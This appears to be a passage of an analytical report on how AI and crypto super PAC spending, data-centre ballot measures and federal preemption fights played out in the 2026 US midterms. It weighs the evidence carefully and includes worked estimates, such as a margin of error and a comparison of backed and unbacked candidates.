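The parties gave voters a real choice on data centres. Newsweek rated every member of Congress on AI from 1 for a sceptic to 5 for a "booster", and on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The party averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. Voters could therefore use their choice of party to express a dislike of data centres, but much less to express a general fear of AI.

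This is one reason to believe that opposition to data centres helped Democrats, as Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) and Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) argue. Mansoor's *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (2026) goes further and treats hatred of data centres as the election's clearest message. The polls reasonably support the view that it helped, but prices, corruption and Trump are better candidates for the main message, since far more voters put them first or disapproved of the president's record on them.

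### Separating AI from the national swing

Democrats made gains far beyond the races in which AI groups spent money. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that by the afternoon of 5 November they had a net gain of 262 seats in state legislatures and had increased their numbers in 54 chambers across 33 states. Republicans had not increased theirs in any. In the four states that Navigator Research surveyed, which Trump had won by an average of 13 points, most voters had an unfavourable opinion of him by August, and 68 per cent rated the economy negatively. A Republican backed by AI groups could expect to lose votes for those reasons alone.

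The right comparison is between Republicans who had the backing and similar Republicans who didn't. For each candidate, a researcher would calculate how far the party's share of the vote fell from the previous election, and then subtract one group's average from the other's:

effect of backing = average change for backed candidates − average change for unbacked candidates

If backed Republicans lost seven points on average and unbacked Republicans in similar seats lost six, the estimated effect of the backing would be minus one point. The seats would have to be similar in at least their past voting, the candidate's incumbency, and each side's spending.

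Newsweek's scorecard comes closest to such a comparison, but it doesn't give the share of AI boosters among Republicans who won. Of the 15 House Republicans whose defeats it had counted by the day after the election, 13 (87 per cent) were boosters, and Newsweek concluded that the lawmakers keenest on AI were the most likely to lose. That doesn't follow without the figure for winners. If 85 per cent of Republicans in competitive seats were boosters, we would expect about 13 of the 15 losers to be boosters even if AI had no effect.

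The Senate figures are weaker still. Two of the five defeated Republican senators were rated as boosters, which Newsweek reports as "60 percent". That figure is right only if Graham counts as a third, and Newsweek includes her because of the money spent on her behalf, not because of a booster score. The scorecard also rates positions, so it can't show whether voters reacted to donors.

A proper comparison of backed and unbacked candidates would be difficult because AI groups chose whom to support. Sledge found that they mostly avoided contested general-election races, so most of their wins don't show whether the backing affected voters. In the few close races they entered, they may have been trying to rescue allies who were already in trouble, as Rouhandeh thought. If the groups spent money on candidates because they were polling poorly, those candidates would do worse than unbacked ones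 even if no voter cared who had paid.

There were also too few cases. Leading the Future and Alliance for a Better Future, the two main groups for lighter rules, supported about six Republicans between them in close general-election races. If results in similar seats typically differ from the average by about four points, an assumption that may be generous, the margin of error for six candidates would be:

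1.96 × 4 ÷ √6 = 3.2 points

Even a comparison with a perfect set of unbacked candidates could not detect a backlash of one or two points. It would also measure only the net effect of the advertising, which is the votes it won minus the votes lost because of who funded it. A net effect of zero could mean that voters ignored the advertisements, or that persuasion and backlash were equally strong.

The results for Republicans backed by the Public First Action network are a rough test of whether there was a backlash against AI. The network wanted stricter rules, so voters angry about AI had little reason to punish its candidates. Most of its Republicans still lost, while the Democrats it backed won. Party explains these results better than AI does, and it probably also explains most of the defeats of candidates backed by the AI industry.

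### Forty of 41 local votes

Voters could express an opinion on data centres much more directly in local ballot measures. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 such measures, more than half of them in Ohio, and the side that wanted to limit development won 40. Voters had also favoured limits in all six local measures decided earlier in the year.

Ballot measures are much easier to interpret than candidate elections because voters answer a single question about the issue, usually with real consequences for where they live. They don't have to find out who paid for an advertisement, decide whether to blame a candidate, vote against their party, or weigh a data centre against the price of groceries.

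Bonatesta's breakdown also lets readers check whether people were voting "no" on everything, as voters sometimes do when they are suspicious of a proposal or don't understand it. *Data Centers on the Ballot*, a tracker by the firm Redbud Consulting, sorts the measures by what a "yes" vote would do so that readers can make the same check.

| A "yes" vote would | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
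| Restrict or oppose data centres | 27 | 1 |
| Allow or support data centres | 0 | 13 |

With one exception, voters approved restrictions and rejected development, so they evidently understood the questions and had a preference. The measures they approved included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centres.

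Forty out of 41 still isn't an estimate of national opinion, because communities tend to hold such votes where somebody has proposed a data centre or residents have organised against one. Some of the contests were also closely related, with four about rezoning land in Wilmington, Ohio. Nine of the 41 were non-binding. National surveys show majority opposition too, but by smaller margins. Gallup found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, according to Newsweek, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports "big majorities" against one among people who voted in November.

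However, the measures were about buildings, which people can object to for reasons unrelated to AI. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voters' approval for any development that takes up over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or needs over 500,000 gallons of water daily. Those limits would also apply to a factory. In Perry, Ohio, voters required developers of very large data centres to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax incentives. A resident could use a chatbot every day and still support both measures, or fear AI but vote for a data centre because the town needs the tax revenue.

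Some objections to data centres were about technology more broadly. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called the centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether they would be used to collect more personal information. When researchers explained that the centres support services such as satellite navigation and Netflix, some participants replied that those already worked well enough. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought general anxiety about AI affected how people saw the buildings, but warned against dismissing their complaints about bills, water and the environment as irrational.

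Between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two surveys, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, while views of AI's effect on the country hardly changed. If the opposition came mainly from distrust of AI, that distrust should have risen too.

Persily also noticed little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in the votes to restrict data centres, so many Republicans must have voted against a data centre and still voted for a Republican candidate on the same day. This fits Cygnal's finding that AI drove very few votes.

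Results in Ohio could show whether wariness of AI changed some votes. Brown ran for the Senate there in both 2024 and 2026, and 21 of the 41 local measures were in the state. A researcher could compare the change in Brown's share of the vote in towns that held a measure with the change in similar towns that didn't. A noticeably larger gain where residents had been fighting a data centre would be good evidence that the issue moved votes between candidates. However, Brown faced a different Republican each time, and a local measure can bring different people to the polls.

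## What did the industries get for their money in law?

Leading the Future's donors did not get a national law overriding state AI laws in 2026. The crypto industry got a major law in 2025, after its first big election campaign, but by the summer of 2026 the bill it wanted most was in trouble. Super PACs can still influence legislation without winning elections if their spending frightens politicians they haven't attacked yet.

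### Attacking one lawmaker to warn the others

A network spent $8 million attacking Alex Bores, and that may be enough to deter other politicians from sponsoring AI laws, whether or not the advertising caused his primary defeat. Josh Vlasto, Leading the Future's co-leader, made the warning explicit, saying that Bores was "not the last, and he's certainly not the only". According to Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*, which summarises a news report, defeating candidates like Bores could signal to politicians across the country that they might lose an election if they oppose the technology industry.

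Fairshake had already used the method. In 2024 it spent $10 million against Katie Porter's Senate campaign in California, Fortune reported. Porter finished far behind Adam Schiff in the primary and might have lost anyway, but other candidates could see what happened to her. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, quoted in Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics*, wrote that no industry had so openly used its campaign funds as "a looming threat (or reward) to discipline lawmakers".

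Both AI camps also reward candidates. The Public First Action network spent more than $950,000 supporting Celeste Maloy, a Republican congresswoman from Utah, partly because it saw her as "someone who's worked the issue" of AI regulation. Her primary opponent, whose position on the state's big data-centre dispute was similar to hers, suspected the network had a different motive, because Maloy had succeeded Chris Stewart, one of its leaders, in Congress.

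Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Wieder in *'I got crushed'* that technology companies used to ask Washington only to "leave us alone", but the crypto industry realised that "there's no substitute for building up political power". Molly White, a technology critic, thinks the super PACs' influence comes mainly from fear.

Sherrod Brown won in Ohio despite $64 million of crypto spending, and White calls the groups' dominance "significantly diminished". The defeat did a lot of damage to Fairshake's influence if that influence depends on looking unbeatable, but less if it depends on having money, staff and allies in office.

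The threat to any one lawmaker is roughly the chance of becoming a target multiplied by the harm an attack would do. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election, enough for two more campaigns as large as the one against Bores. If ten members of Congress defied the network, each would have a one-in-five chance of facing such a campaign, but if 100 did, the chance would fall to one in 50. Because each lawmaker's risk falls as more defy the network, deterring the first few may also deter many others.

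### Lawmakers who weren't frightened

People began to doubt the threat well before November. After the New York primary, a Politico article reposted by Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports AI safety laws, argued that the super PACs opposed to regulation were losing their "fear factor". Brad Carson of the Public First Action network said he was eager for another expensive fight. Kovacevich thought Carson's side was making excuses for Bores's defeat: "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." Leading the Future announced $600,000 for Jay Feely, a Republican in a competitive Arizona primary, so it was not yet limiting itself to safe candidates.

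The crypto industry may also have made enemies of some candidates it failed to defeat. Its most expensive failed primary campaigns were against three Democrats, Juliana Stratton, La Shawn Ford and Oliver Gilbert, who all went on to win in November. They will vote on crypto bills knowing that the industry tried to keep them out of Congress.

Opponents can also use a super PAC's support against a candidate. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) includes an advertisement attacking Laurie Buckhout, a Republican candidate in North Carolina, over her support from an AI super PAC. The group, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, found Democratic advertising on "tech accountability" in 136 races for Congress or governor. It had found only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024.

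The count shows that many Democrats were willing to criticise the industry in public. It is weaker evidence of what they will do in office. Many of the advertisements were about data centres and the cost of living, and a candidate can blame a data centre for high electricity bills without voting for a law that OpenAI opposes.

Deterrence is difficult to measure because when it works, nobody introduces the bill. One possible test is to compare retiring members of Congress, whom a super PAC can't threaten with defeat, with colleagues from the same party and similar districts who planned to run again. If the retiring members supported AI regulation more often, fear of the super PACs would be a plausible reason. If the two groups behaved alike, the threat would probably be weaker than White believes.

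### Four attempts at federal preemption

Supporters of federal preemption made four main attempts to stop or override state AI laws between July 2025 and June 2026. The last two offered something in return.

| Attempt | Offered in return | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, July 2025 | No national AI rules | The Senate removed it from a budget bill |
| Executive order, December 2025 | No national AI rules | State laws stayed on the books |
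| Draft bill in the House, 4 June 2026 | Audits of leading AI developers | House Democrats rejected it within hours |
| White House offer, reported 10 June 2026 | Three online safety measures | Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by late October |

The Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Leading the Future launched the following month, so its donors knew from the start that Congress had little support for preempting state laws without national rules to replace them.

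President Trump then tried to act without Congress. His order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. But a president can't cancel a state law by order. Federal law overrides state law when Congress has passed a statute, or when an agency uses powers that Congress gave it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal move towards preemption since that month.

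A more serious offer came in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill to block state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The 269-page draft, called the Great American AI Act, would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

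The audits did not win over the bill's critics. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Labour unions and consumer advocates objected too, and Trahan's own party turned against the bill on the day of its release. The dispute was therefore as much about which safeguards should accompany preemption as about whether to preempt state laws at all. Anthropic, a donor to Public First Action, had said, for example, that it would accept preemption if Congress passed stronger safeguards.

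Within a week, the White House was offering a different trade, in which it would support the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act (which covers unauthorised digital copies of people's voices and likenesses) and federal age verification in return for an end to state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reports that free-speech groups objected. The package might have attracted lawmakers worried about children, but it gave little to those worried about dangerous AI systems, and it drew opponents who did not object to preemption itself.

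### A promise instead of a law

On 29 September, five weeks before the election, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor to check them, and a board committee at each company to review the results. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, although they had given money to opposing super PAC networks.

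Trump called the accord "morally binding". It did not preempt state laws, and it left open making its steps compulsory later. Two days after the election, Trump's former press secretary Sean Spicer (2026) urged Republicans in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* to write the accord into law, arguing that this would help the party win the issue by 2028.

The accord gave Leading the Future's side light rules but not the national law it wanted. The other camp got a promise of outside audits with no legal means of enforcing them, and the state laws it wanted to protect survived. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reported on 26 October that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law.

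The patchwork of state laws was still in place on 7 December, when Smith (2026) predicted in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the midterms would not end it but could lead to a federal standard. Democrats take control of both chambers in January and can then block any preemption bill they dislike. But Trump can veto strict national rules, and most bills will still need some Republican votes in the Senate. If the parties can't agree, the state laws will remain in force.

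Manny Rutinel, who sponsored Colorado's AI law, and Scott Wiener, who wrote AI transparency legislation in California, won seats in the House. Curi had singled out their races as a sign of how many members of the next Congress would resist the industry's efforts to limit regulation.

### Pressure on the states

New York passed its AI safety law, the RAISE Act, but only after Governor Kathy Hochul weakened it. In Utah, Doug Fiefia resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. Axios describes the bill as an early target of the administration's campaign against state regulation.

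Colorado had been one of the first states to pass a broad AI law, and by October the law was in a court fight that Addicting Info called the test case. A ruling against it could discourage other states from passing similar laws, even if Congress did nothing. In California, OpenAI was hiring lobbyists to resist new rules, according to Transformer.

These cases don't suggest that pressure reliably stops state laws. The clearest concession was in New York, where the governor had several reasons to compromise.

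### Crypto's law and its stalled bill

The crypto industry has a better claim that its election spending brought results. In July 2025, Congress passed a law regulating stablecoins, crypto tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. That month, the House also passed the CLARITY Act, 294 to 134. White judged that the industry's 2024 strategy had "worked", citing favourable bills, weakened regulators and crypto executives' access to the president.

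Trump's victory in 2024 could explain much of that, because he had campaigned as a friend of crypto and chose the new regulators himself. It explains the stablecoin law less well, because Republicans held only 53 Senate seats and needed Democratic votes. Democrats had just seen Brown lose, and fear that the industry would spend against them too may have helped, although some also thought stablecoins needed rules.

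The CLARITY Act made slower progress in the Senate. Bernie Moreno, the Republican who had beaten Brown, called the end of May an effective deadline for passing it, according to The Nation (2026). By July, White wrote in *An unserious offer* that the bill might be dead. Democrats wanted ethics rules in the bill, and Trump had endorsed a Republican compromise that would expire when he left office. White concluded that the industry had spent $200 million on a bill that Democrats could not support, and that the president was unwilling to accept real limits on his own crypto interests.

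More advertising could not easily have solved that problem, because the dispute was partly about the president's own conduct. If Congress doesn't pass the CLARITY Act before its term ends in early January, the bill will lapse. Its supporters would then have to start again in a Congress led by Democrats, with Brown back in the Senate and without Bryan Steil, one of crypto's most useful allies in the House.

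### Lobbying and other ways to be heard

Companies can also try to change laws by lobbying, or paying people to make their case directly to lawmakers and officials. Unlike a super PAC, a lobbyist can discuss the wording of a bill with the politician writing it. Federal lobbyists must regularly report how much they spend and which subjects they work on, but not everything they ask for.

The technology industry was late to seek political influence. Wieder notes that Google hired its first in-house Washington lobbyist only after going public, while OpenAI and Anthropic became major political players before their own planned share sales. Some participants in AI policy have influence without paying for campaigns. Gage identifies a group of "pragmatists" who shape the text of bills but had no super PAC money in the midterms.

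Lobbyists probably have most influence on issues that few other people follow. In the 2025 budget bill, before Leading the Future existed, the industry got tax breaks for research and development that, according to Tech Oversight, it had sought for years, but it failed to keep the moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed. Many other industries also wanted the tax breaks, and few voters had strong opinions about them, whereas the moratorium had organised opponents in both parties and in the states.

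The effect of lobbying is hard to separate from that of super PACs because both often press the same politicians at the same time. Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores in November 2025, while Hochul was deciding what to do with the RAISE Act. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reported that Hochul was considering a weaker version, and quoted Brendan Fischer of the Campaign Legal Center as saying that megadonors were pressuring officeholders in both parties to follow the industry's agenda. The timing is consistent with Hochul fearing the super PAC, accepting the companies' arguments, or simply wanting a law closer to California's.

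Some people work on both lobbying and super PACs. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global policy work, reportedly helped conceive the super PAC Leading the Future. The super PAC can affect a lawmaker's meeting with an OpenAI lobbyist even if neither of them mentions it.

A comparison between states could help separate the effects of lobbying from those of super PAC threats. Among AI bills that companies lobbied against, researchers would compare how often legislators weakened them in states where a super PAC had threatened a sponsor and in states where none had. Similar rates would suggest that lobbying caused most of the weakening.

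Neither method guarantees good treatment from the president. In June 2026, the Trump administration banned foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most powerful model, which forced the company to restrict access for everyone. Technology companies have also courted Trump with gifts, including large donations to his inauguration and most of the funding for a $300 million White House ballroom. Tech Oversight says the administration later dropped investigations into some of their practices. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't establish that the gifts were the reason.

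### What the donors plan next

Stan reports that Sam Altman said in October, before the general election, that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The losses in November therefore can't have prompted his remark. It was also awkward for OpenAI's president, Brockman, because he was one of Leading the Future's largest donors.

Leading the Future has said it will carry on to 2028. It has $20 million left, less than a third of what Fairshake had left after the election. Fairshake's reserve is slightly smaller than it was at the end of the 2024 campaign.

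Donors have a reason to keep spending even if they doubt that it works, because much larger sums are at stake. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the midterms. Smith connects the fall to the change of control in Congress, though investors may have had other worries as well. The $250 million that AI and crypto groups spent on the elections is one ten-thousandth of that loss, so a donor could think even a very small chance of better laws is worth the money.

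Democrats will have to decide how to treat these donors. Tech Oversight warns that returning to Silicon Valley fundraisers and light regulation would betray the party's promises and lose it votes in 2028. Democrats could be strongly tempted to do so, because OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing share sales that could bring the companies and their executives billions of dollars before the next presidential election.
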